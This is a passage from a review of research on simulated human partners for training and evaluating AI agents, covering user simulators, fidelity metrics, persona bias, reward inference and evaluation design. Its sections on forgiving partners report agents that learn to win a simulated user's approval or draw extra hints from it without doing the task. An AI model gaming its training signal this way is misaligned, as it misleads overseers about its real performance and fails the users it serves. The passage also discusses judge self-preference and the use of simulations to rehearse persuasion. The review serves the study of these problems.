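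A more capable role-playing model did not clearly help either. When Suh and colleagues switched the persona model to Qwen3-32B, the resulting assistant had a 63% win rate against the untrained one, which was not a significant improvement. Size did help when the simulated users were fine-tuned models, with win rates of 68%, 68% and 75% for assistants trained with models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters.

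The researchers trained only one assistant with each simulated user, so some of the differences could be due to luck in training. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since all three assistants trained with fine-tuned users did better than all five trained with role-play. The benefit probably depends on the task. On WildBench, the advantage over plain role-play was largest in creative writing and not significant in mathematics or coding. The human study covered only writing, so its 58% may overstate the benefit for other kinds of work.

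### Drivers that crash and drivers that teach

In *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility*, Jiang, Kulic and colleagues (2026) found that simply choosing the most realistic partner, as these results might suggest, often fails. They tested this rule in two settings. In one, an autonomous car learned to drive fast and safely among simulated drivers. In the other, a robot hand learned to meet a simulated human hand that was passing it an object.

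The study, published in October 2026, compared eight driver models. Three followed standard traffic rules about speed and distance, with some settings fitted to recordings of German motorways. Three were neural networks that imitated the recorded drivers, and two accelerated and steered at random. For the handover, the researchers compared six models of the person's hand, fitted to recordings of people passing a baton. They trained policies with each model separately, repeating each run with three random seeds.

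They then tested every policy with a second set of models, which they had fitted to different recordings. They used a policy's average reward across this set to measure the training value of the partner it had trained with. They also measured each partner's fidelity in many ways, for example by comparing its speeds and distances with those of real drivers.

To find out whether a fidelity measure is a good guide, Jiang and colleagues calculated its regret:

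regret = (best average reward − average reward with the chosen partner) / (best average reward − worst average reward)

The chosen partner is the one that scores highest on the fidelity measure. Suppose policies trained with four partners earn 20, 24, 26 and 30. If the policy trained with the chosen partner earns 24, the measure's regret is (30 − 24) / (30 − 20) = 0.6. Regret ranges from 0, when the chosen partner is the best one to train with, to 1, when it is the worst.

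No measure worked reliably. One of the simplest averages the differences between simulated and human behaviour over several features, such as speed and acceleration. Among the drivers, it picked a neural clone, with a regret of 0. In the handover, it picked a model whose movements also looked human to the researchers, but the regret was 1. The best handover partner ranked fifth of six for human-likeness on this measure.

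Small technical choices also changed the results. The Fréchet distance compares the average and spread of simulated behaviour with those of human behaviour, after a neural network has compressed each recording into a few numbers. Among the drivers, its regret ranged from 0 to 0.85 when the researchers changed only the size of that network. A designer would have to train all the policies to know which size to trust, which would make the measure unnecessary.

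The driver with the highest training value was a clone with a crash rate of 63%. Two of the rule-based models never crashed, yet one of them had a regret of 0.85. Jiang and colleagues suggest that erratic drivers taught the car to cope with danger, much as practice against a difficult opponent can. But the two random models crashed even more (91% and 98%) and trained poor policies, perhaps because their behaviour had too little structure to learn from. A random driver still scored as the most human-like of the eight on one fidelity measure, which was based only on speed relative to the car in front. Choosing that driver gave a regret of 0.45.

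The test may have favoured policies trained with erratic partners. Five of the eight kinds of driver in the test set were neural or random models, which had crashed often in the earlier comparison. Cars trained among dangerous drivers were therefore well prepared for the test, but might have less of an advantage among real drivers, who rarely crash.

One result is harder to explain this way. When the test drivers followed IDM, a rule-based model that almost never crashes, the policy trained with IDM earned 26.9, less than the policies trained with any of the three neural models. In theory, no policy can beat the best response to a given partner. But the car trained for only 40,000 steps and may not have reached the best response to IDM, and it may have learned useful habits faster with other drivers.

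No people took part in these tests, so the study measures how well policies carry over to other simulated people. The results show that a fidelity score can be a poor way to choose a training partner, but they are not evidence that real drivers would prefer, or be safer with, the car that trained among clones that crashed.

### Real people in place of simulated customers

Designers also use simulated people to test agents, and an unrealistic partner can make a trained agent look better than it is. Zhou, Sun and colleagues measured this effect in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), using τ-bench, a set of customer service tasks for airlines and shops. Normally, a language model plays a customer who wants, for example, a refund or a new flight, while the agent looks up records and applies the company's policies. Zhou and colleagues gave the customer's part to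 451 people, who covered each of 165 tasks three times. They also had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most general-purpose models as customers, succeeding in up to 77.8% of conversations. Simulated customers tended to give all the relevant details at once, stay polite and quietly change approach when something went wrong. Real customers were briefer and sometimes argued. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages were short, compared with 29% of people's.

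To summarise such differences, the researchers created the User-Sim Index, which averages six scores out of 100. Four describe behaviour. For each feature of behaviour, such as the share of short messages, they calculate:

similarity = 100 × 2 × (smaller of the two values) / (simulated value + human value)

For GPT-4o's short messages, this gives 100 × 2 × 1 / 30, or about 7. Each behaviour score is the average similarity over several features. The fifth score measures how closely the agent's success rate with simulated customers matches its success rate with people on tasks of similar difficulty. The sixth measures how closely simulated customers' ratings of the agent match human ratings.

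The table compares people with DeepSeek-V3.1, the highest-scoring simulator, and with UserLM-8B, a smaller model fine-tuned to write like a user. The scores for people come from comparing separate groups who did the same tasks.

| | People | DeepSeek-V3.1 | UserLM-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 30.8 |
| Sharing information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 50.8 |
| Asking for and giving clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 56.8 |
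| Reacting to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 80.0 |
| Agent's success rate | 91.9 | 88.1 | 86.0 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 67.4 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 62.0 |

The behaviour scores compare averages, so a simulator could score 100 on short messages even if every simulated customer wrote the same share of them. The index also gives style as much weight as success rates, although an agent may cope easily with an unusually polite customer. Zhou and colleagues recommend reporting the parts of the index separately.

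UserLM-8B's low score seems to conflict with the results of Suh and colleagues, whose best simulated user followed a similar recipe. The difference in tasks may explain this. Simulated customers in τ-bench have to follow detailed instructions, and Zhou and colleagues think the fine-tuned models were too weak at this. UserLM-8B sometimes introduced itself as the customer service agent. Suh and colleagues used open-ended conversations, in which the simulated user needed only a general goal. Their model was also larger than UserLM-8B. Zhou and colleagues did not train any agents, so we can't tell from their study whether simulated users with a higher index train better agents.

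The reward in τ-bench often doesn't match people's judgments of success, which would affect training. The agent earns the reward if the company's records end up exactly as the task specifies. People considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that earned no reward, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that did earn it. Replacing this reward with a simulated customer's opinion would bring other errors. GPT-5.1 rated the agent as more human-like than people did, by more than half the rating scale. An agent can therefore train with realistic partners and still learn to pursue something that real customers don't value.

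The researchers also tried to correct the GPT-5 mini simulator with a persona based on their findings about real customers. In a small test with 50 tasks, some of its habits became more human, but its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, which suggests that changing one habit through a prompt can disturb others.

### Simulators trained to be useful

By October 2026, researchers were training simulated users specifically to serve as environments for agents. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated user on the user's side of human conversations, then added reports in which users explained why they sent a message and how they felt about the reply. MIMESIS learned to write private reasoning like these reports before each message. The researchers also trained it on 13 behaviours common among real users, including refusing to clarify a request and gradually changing what they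 want.

The reports come from the same people whose messages the model imitates, so they are unusually close to the paired data needed to simulate attitudes. But they explain particular messages. For example, a person who writes "I asked again because the answer was too long" has not said how much they trust others or what they consider fair.

Phan and colleagues then kept the simulator fixed and trained agents with it. They tested the agents in eight environments with nine simulated users that the agents had not encountered in training. Agents trained with the 9-billion-parameter version of MIMESIS averaged 29.5 points, compared with 26.1 for agents trained with GPT-5.5 as the user. The MIMESIS-trained agents scored higher with all nine test users, by 1.5 to 4.6 points.

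Another method uses the simulated user's private reasoning as feedback. After a conversation, a coaching model reads that reasoning and the user's next message, then writes a note on how the agent could have responded better. Training reinforces the parts of the agent's original response that fit the note. This method raised the average to 31.1, even though the agent receives no notes when it is in use.

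In this case, the simulator that scored higher on several tests of fidelity also had the higher training value, at least when measured with other simulators. The comparison can't show which part of MIMESIS helped, because the researchers did not train an agent with a version that lacked the users' own explanations. They also did not test the trained agents with people. They compared several simulators with human customers on τ-bench, but the success rate they give for a GPT-5.5 agent with human customers, 63.6%, is the same as the one Zhou and colleagues measured with GPT-5.2, so this comparison may mix results from two agents.

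Chopra, Ghate and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, tested their agents with people. They had a language model repeatedly rewrite a program that generates personas, and kept the versions whose simulated customers behaved most like recorded ones. To score well, each persona had to look human, and the set had to cover the range of human behaviour. Asking a model for ten varied personas worked much less well. The program's best personas contained practical instructions, such as answering only one of the agent's questions at a time.

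The researchers used supervised learning, not reinforcement learning, to fine-tune one copy of an agent on successful conversations with ordinary simulated customers and a second copy on a mixture of those conversations and conversations with the new personas. In 239 chats with 36 people, the agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of tasks, compared with 29.5% for the other. It also took unwanted actions less often (10.2% against 18.6%).

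These differences are encouraging but uncertain. If each agent had about 120 chats, a seven-percentage-point gap in success could easily be chance, especially because several chats with the same person are not independent. The personas also came from records of behaviour rather than surveys, so a persona might describe a customer as protective of their privacy even though the customer never said so.

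### A test protocol for surveyed attitudes

These studies suggest how to measure the training value of partners built from stated attitudes. A test would have four steps.

1. **Hold the learner fixed.** Every agent starts from the same policy and has the same algorithm, reward and amount of training. Repeating each run with several random seeds shows how much the results vary by luck.
2. **Vary the partner model.** Some agents train with partners built from survey answers, and others with clones of recorded players or with partners made without human data.
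3. **Cross-test.** Each agent plays with every type of partner, including models fitted to people whose data played no part in training. An agent that does well only with its own training partner has probably learned that partner's quirks.
4. **Use new people.** Researchers assign participants to agents at random, without telling them how each agent was trained, and record both the reward and the participants' own judgement of how the game went.

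The cross-tests can rule out fragile agents cheaply, but they can't replace the final test with people, since all the simulated partners may share an unrealistic habit. The experiments with the resource allocator show that large-scale human tests are possible. When such tests would cost too much, Zhou and colleagues suggest giving people a smaller set of tasks that covers each subject and includes easy and hard cases, then checking whether the ranking of the agents stays the same.

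The most informative addition would be an attitude-only condition, in which a language model plays each partner from one respondent's survey answers, without records of play. Its value would come from comparing the agent trained with these partners to other agents.

| Partners of the other agent | What it would mean if the attitude-only agent did better with people |
|---|---|
| The same language model without profiles | Profiles improve training |
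| The same model with invented profiles that are equally varied | Real answers add something beyond variety |
| A varied population made without human data | Surveying people is worth more than generating variety automatically |
| Clones of recorded players | A survey can be a better basis for training than the available records of play |

The same test could include the comparison suggested earlier for the resource game, between clones with real answers, shuffled answers and no answers. For the attitude-only partners, researchers would have to shuffle the answers to each question separately. If they gave each respondent's complete set of answers to someone else, the simulated population would contain the same profiles, and the agent's training wouldn't change. Shuffling each question separately keeps the share of people who trust others and the share who are generous, but breaks the link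 between the two. If an agent trained with these shuffled partners did worse with real people, the combinations of attitudes would matter for training.

A poor result for the attitude-only agent could mean that the attitudes have little influence on play or that the language model turns them into the wrong moves. To tell these apart, researchers could have some of the respondents play the game themselves, and use those games only to check the simulated versions. If the respondents' answers predicted their own moves but not those of their simulated versions, the problem would be in how the model converts attitudes into moves.

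The human test would need roughly 700 independent conversations with each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 29.5% to 36.4%, the difference in the study by Chopra and colleagues. The new participants should also answer the attitude questions before they play, so that researchers can see whether the agent with the best average result does badly with a particular group, such as people who expect others to overfish.

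## Errors that a simplified model of people passes on

A trial can show that an agent does badly with some people, but it may not show why. The cause is often the simulated partners the agent trained with. Training rewards the agent for whatever works on those partners, including behavior that works only because the designer left something out of the simulation.

### Partners that forgive everything

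Suppose an agent and a partner play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. In each round, they earn 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 and the other player earns nothing. If the simulated partner always cooperates, the agent's best response is to defect every time, which earns it 50 points. Against a real partner who starts by cooperating and then copies the agent's last move, constant defection would earn the agent 14 points and the partner 9. If the agent instead cooperated until the last round and then defected, it would earn 32 and the partner 27.

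When a language model plays the partner, the designer may not know how forgiving the model is. *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* (2026) warns that simulated users may accept an agent's errors, so the agent can learn to win their approval instead of completing the task. To address this, the paper proposes training the simulated user to behave more like real users.

*LOGIGEN* (2026) reports an experiment on this kind of exploitation, in which researchers trained two copies of a customer service agent with customers played by DeepSeek-V3.2. One copy's customers ran at a temperature of 0.1, which made their replies predictable, and the other's ran at a temperature of 1. The agent with predictable customers earned more reward during training. But when GPT-4.1 played the customers in retail tasks, this agent's score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply,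 while its score with DeepSeek-V3.2 stayed high. The agent trained with more varied customers kept its score with GPT-4.1 and eventually overtook the other. The researchers think the first agent had learned phrasings that drew extra hints from its training partner. They inferred this from the scores, and no people took part in the experiment.

A penalty for departing from human play can limit exploitation. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* adds one because a best response may include odd moves that make a fixed partner play slightly better. Suppose people choose an odd move 1% of the time, and a flaw in the partner makes it worth 3 points more than the alternative. Under the earlier human-anchor formula, the agent chooses that move 17% of the time at λ = 1 and 80% at λ = 0.5. The penalty also does little to prevent exploitation that people already engage in,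 such as defecting against someone who always cooperates.

### People the simulation leaves out

If the simulated population varies too little, it harms the people it leaves out. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, examined who these people might be. They compared four language models from 2023 with 3,200 people in the United States, covering 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Each model answered open questions as a person with a given identity, such as a woman or a person with impaired vision.

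On nearly every measure, the models' answers varied less than those of people with the same identity. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 tended to cover only three. Models playing non-binary people often described the difficulty of having their pronouns ignored, as if all non-binary people had the same experience. Real participants gave more varied accounts, and one used both "he" and "they".

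The models also tended to describe some groups as outsiders do. Wang and colleagues had people imitate members of groups they did not belong to, and compared these imitations with the members' own answers. When asked what life is like in American society, the models gave answers closer to the imitations than to the members' own answers in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When GPT-4 was asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see images of crowds at the border.

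Wang and colleagues trace both faults to training. Online text rarely states its author's identity, so a phrase such as "a blind person" often appears in text written about blind people rather than by them. Training also rewards the most likely text, which favours typical answers over unusual ones. The Stanford simulations showed that newer models still have the problem.

If a simulated person describes a trait but doesn't act accordingly, an agent trained with it could be unprepared for real people who have that trait. Suppose one player in twenty has impaired vision and needs three seconds to respond to a change on the screen, while the others need one. If the simulated version of this player mentions its poor eyesight but reacts as fast as everyone else, the agent never learns to wait. Even if the agent fails completely with these players, its average score falls by only about 5%.

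There are partial remedies:

- **Names.** Giving the simulated person a name common among Black Americans, instead of the label "Black man" or "Black woman", usually brought answers closer to those of Black participants. It helped less with White identities.
- **Temperature.** At 1.4, GPT-4's text became incoherent, and its meaning still varied less than people's answers did.
- **Other descriptions.** Random personas produced as wide a range of answers as demographic labels, or wider, in most of the models. A designer who only wants varied partners can therefore avoid the labels and their stereotypes.
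- **Base models.** *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) recommends language models that have not yet had training to follow instructions, because that training reduces variety even when the prompt includes a persona.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, accept that every simulation has to generalise about groups, but argue that language models do so without representing how beliefs, values and circumstances occur together. Complete sets of survey answers preserve some of these links, but only for groups the survey reached.

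### Partners whose attitudes never change

People change how they play as a game goes on. *Online Learning in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to Mimic Human Behavior* (2020) combined 168,386 decisions from experiments with real money, in which cooperation fell from about 70% to about 40%. A simulated partner that cooperated at a constant rate of 55% could match the average and still cooperate too little at the start and too much at the end.

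Players also react to what others have done. In the flood game of Møller and colleagues, one player complained to the AI assistant that others had contributed much less in the last round, and decided to keep contributing five tokens, one less than an equal share of the target.

Simulated people with prompted personas can be too consistent in some conversations, even though their personas may fade in long ones. In *Controllable User Simulation* (2026), a language model judged how well each conversation fitted a description of the user. Real conversations scored 0.89, and those of prompted simulators scored 0.96. The gap was smaller with a judge from another company (0.82 and 0.85).

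A designer can instead give the partner a rule for changing. For example, the partner could start with a 70% chance of cooperating and, after each round, move a tenth of the way towards 100% if the agent cooperated or towards zero if it defected. After ten rounds, the chance would be about 90% with an agent that always cooperated and 24% with one that always defected. Exploiting this partner makes it less likely to cooperate later, so the agent can learn not to exploit it. The designer has to estimate the speed of change from records of repeated play, because a single questionnaire can't show how quickly someone loses trust.

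### Learning the wrong values

In the setups described so far, the designer gives the agent its reward. The agent can also try to infer what a person values from what they do, a method called inverse reinforcement learning. This requires a model of how people turn their values into actions, and a false model can lead the agent to infer the wrong values.

Suppose a player at the lake can take 20 tons of fish or 10. If they take 10, the 10 tons left behind double, and the five players share them equally the next month. So the player would give up 10 tons now, and later get 4 while the others get 16 in total. The player values a ton for someone else at 0.8 of a ton for themselves, and next month's fish at half of this month's. The later fish are then worth 0.5 × (4 + 0.8 × 16) = 8.4 tons to the player, less than the 10 given up, so the player takes 20. An agent that assumes people value both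 months equally would mistake this impatience for selfishness, and conclude that the player values a ton for someone else at less than 0.375 of their own.

*Human irrationality* (2021) tested this kind of mistake in simulations. Inference suffered far more when the agent assumed everyone was close to rational than when it knew about their irrationality.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, studied how accurate the model of a person has to be. In their setting, the agent estimates θ, the unknown numbers in the reward, by choosing the values that make the person's recorded actions most likely under its model of that person.

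Hong and colleagues proved a worst case for actions on a continuous scale, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model and any set of recorded actions, there could be a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, yet for whom the squared error in θ is more than half the largest possible. This person strongly favours the exact actions in the record, but within ranges so narrow that their overall behaviour barely differs from the model's predictions. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely in practice, since the proof constructs the person to fit the data.

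Under other conditions, the error stays bounded:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × average KL(person's policy ‖ assumed policy)

The average covers the situations the person reaches. The bound requires that the logarithm of each action's probability curve downwards as θ changes, and c is the minimum curvature. Roughly, an action that becomes less attractive as a reward rises can't become attractive again as the reward rises further. Hong and colleagues found simple navigation problems that break this condition. They also assumed that a single value of θ fits the data best.

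If c = 1 and the average KL divergence is 0.02, the average squared error is at most 0.04, so the typical error is at most about 0.2. Reducing the divergence to 0.005 halves this limit to 0.1. A better model of people therefore lowers the limit on the error, but halving the limit requires a fourfold reduction in the divergence.

The guarantee can be weak for specific biases. Hong and colleagues derived a limit on the KL when the agent is wrong about a person's discount factor, the fraction of a reward's value that remains after a one-step delay. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.90 and 0.89, the limit is 7.3, which is far too high to be reassuring.

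The errors in their experiments were smaller. In grid mazes and a version of Lunar Lander, they simulated people who were short-sighted, misjudged the effects of their actions or were still learning. Small errors in the model of the person led to small errors in the inferred reward. They also cloned the pooled play of ten people and found that the estimate improved as the assumed model approached the clone. This result is encouraging, but the agent had to infer only one number, the position of the landing pad, and a person's values would take many more.

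Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, were more pessimistic. Two rewards can be numerically close and still rank all policies in opposite orders, so they measured the distance between rewards by comparing their rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent is even slightly wrong about the discount factor or about how actions change the environment, the standard models of behaviour can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred reward and the true one. An error about how randomly the person acts doesn't have this effect.

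The discount factor matters so much because very different rewards can lead to the same behaviour. A reward could include a bonus for entering a state and a penalty for leaving it, adjusted for discounting so that they cancel out. If the bonus is 1,000 points and the discount factor is wrong by 0.01, 10 points no longer cancel, which could outweigh everything the person really values. Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling out such rewards in advance might help, as long as the true reward isn't ruled out too. The SVO rewards described earlier do this by allowing only one or two unknown numbers, but a person's motives may not fit their formulas.

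*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers people who are slightly mistaken about their goal, so that their behaviour fits a reward close to the true one. The reward inferred from this behaviour works in new environments about as well as the person's own mistaken reward, apart from the usual estimation error.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studied people who are still discovering what they like, such as a viewer who tries many genres before settling on thrillers. If the agent knows only that the person's choices improve enough over time, it can learn which action is best by assuming it is the person's latest choice. But it can't always learn how much the person values the alternatives, which it would need to know if the best action became unavailable.

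Another remedy is for the agent to consider several models of people. At the lake, an agent that allowed for discount factors between 0.5 and 1 would conclude only that the player values others' fish at less than their own. That is vague but true, and the agent could then look for better evidence, such as stated attitudes. The SVO slider has no later rounds, so impatience can't affect the answers in the same way.

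### The same model as partner and judge

A test is circular when the same language model plays the partners and judges the agent, as in CollabBench. One problem is that language models tend to favour related models. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), four models judged how agents handled complaints, and each showed its largest preference for agents from its own family, though the effect was much smaller for GPT-5. *GAUGE* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 favoured Claude agents by an extra 0.75 points on a seven-point scale, compared with GPT-5.5 as the judge. This did not overturn the overall ranking, and all four judges in that study largely agreed with a reward that a program could check. But the judges could not reliably rank the top 11 agents, which had close scores, so a designer choosing between two good agents would learn little from their scores.

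*Claw-Eval* (2026) replaced the simulated user and the judge together. Claude Opus 4.6 ranked first of three agents whether Claude, Gemini or GPT models filled the two roles. All three agents scored lower without Claude in those roles, so scores from different set-ups aren't comparable.

A checkable reward removes the judge's bias, but the simulated partner's bias remains. Cross-tests like those of Phan and colleagues reduce dependence on one partner, within the limits described earlier.

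### Consent and rehearsed persuasion

Simulating people also creates risks for the people interviewed. A two-hour interview about someone's health, money and politics may identify them even without a name. Someone who agrees to a research interview has not necessarily agreed to let a company train agents against a simulation of them. If they later withdraw, the researcher can delete the transcript, but an agent already trained with the simulation keeps what it learned.

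Designers could ask for separate consent to each use. They could also build partners from group statistics or draw each of a partner's answers from a different respondent. The last two methods reveal less about any one person but lose the links between a person's attitudes.

Simulated people could also help someone rehearse persuasion. The flood game of Møller and colleagues suggests how much such persuasion could matter, although only real people played it. For cooperative players, the prompt for the assistant that used SVO categories recommended "subtle guilt" about letting the team down. Groups without an assistant met the target in 3.75 of five rounds on average. Groups with a personalised assistant met it in 4.20 rounds when the assistant argued for cooperation and 2.04 when it argued for selfishness. The assistant's effect faded after the first round when it argued for cooperation but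 lasted the whole game when it argued for selfishness.

The selfish assistant usually suggested giving two or three tokens less, while the cooperative one usually suggested one more. Groups without an assistant were already close to the maximum of five rounds. For both reasons, this doesn't prove that selfishness is easier to promote. A short questionnaire was enough to build the profiles.

Someone with simulated versions of their targets could test thousands of arguments on them before using the best one on the real people. Bickley, an economist, reports on a study in *Nature* suggesting that models such as GPT-4 can predict the results of many social science experiments surprisingly well. Targets would get little protection from simulations that exaggerate how persuasive arguments are, because a persuader only needs to know which argument works best. More accurate simulations would make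 this problem worse, so the remedy has to be limiting how people may use them.

### When a simple model is enough

A partner that follows a few written rules avoids some of these faults. Suppose the partner takes 10 tons a month, or 20 after any month in which someone took more than 15. The designer can see before training that an agent could take 15 tons every month without retaliation. The designer might not notice the same gap in a language model's behaviour until the agent found it.

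Simple models also need little data. About 100 people are enough to estimate a cooperation rate to within 10 percentage points, far fewer than a full policy for the lake would require. A simple partner can also adapt. In *Online Learning in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma to Mimic Human Behavior*, two basic learning rules best reproduced the decline in cooperation. One of them usually repeats whichever action has brought the highest reward so far and occasionally picks at random.

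Larooij and Törnberg (2025) argue in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* that a model needs only the accuracy its purpose requires, and that full realism is neither achievable nor desirable. The earlier venture is worth joining if more than 40% of partners cooperate, so a model that assumes a fixed cooperation rate of 55% would lead the agent to the right choice for almost all of the decline from 70% to 40%. The detail this model omits would matter if the agent's own behaviour were causing the decline.

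A model's rules can be easy to read and still leave out something that matters. Larooij and Törnberg give the example of Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which people's preferences about their neighbours are enough to divide a city. The model leaves out structural racism and discrimination in lending.

### Matching remedies to faults

| Remedy | Fault it addresses | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
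| Varied partners | Reliance on one partner's habits | People unlike any of the partners |
| Several models of people | Overconfidence about a person's values | Errors that all the models share |
| Penalty for departing from human play | Exploitation through moves people rarely make | Exploitation that people practise themselves |
| Trials with people | Errors that simulated tests share | Rare groups, slow changes and misuse |

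The evidence for varied partners is mixed. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021) compared Overcooked agents by pairing them with other programs. An agent trained by Fictitious Co-Play scored higher than one trained with a model that imitated human players, even when the test partner was another such model. Its lead was larger with partners that played badly.

But training with difficult partners doesn't always prepare an agent for them. In *Not Every User Says It All*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) simulated customers with incomplete messages by hiding about 40% of their sentences from the agent. On one set of tasks, an agent trained with clear customers succeeded 53.9% of the time with clear customers and 41.2% of the time with incomplete messages. An agent trained on incomplete messages did no better on those messages (39.2%) and worse with clear customers (47.1%). On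 another set of tasks, a prompt that made agents ask for missing details five times as often did not help either.

A different training method worked better. The agent wrote down what the task required and what was still missing, and was trained by comparing its choices in similar situations. This raised a smaller model's success rate on booking tasks with incomplete messages from 72.0% to 76.8%. Difficult partners may therefore help only if the agent can tell which of its choices affected the result.

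Trials with people can miss rare groups too. Chopra and colleagues had 36 people test their agents. If 2% of people share some characteristic, a random sample of that size has a 48% chance of including none of them. Researchers who want to know how an agent treats such people have to recruit them deliberately and report their results separately.
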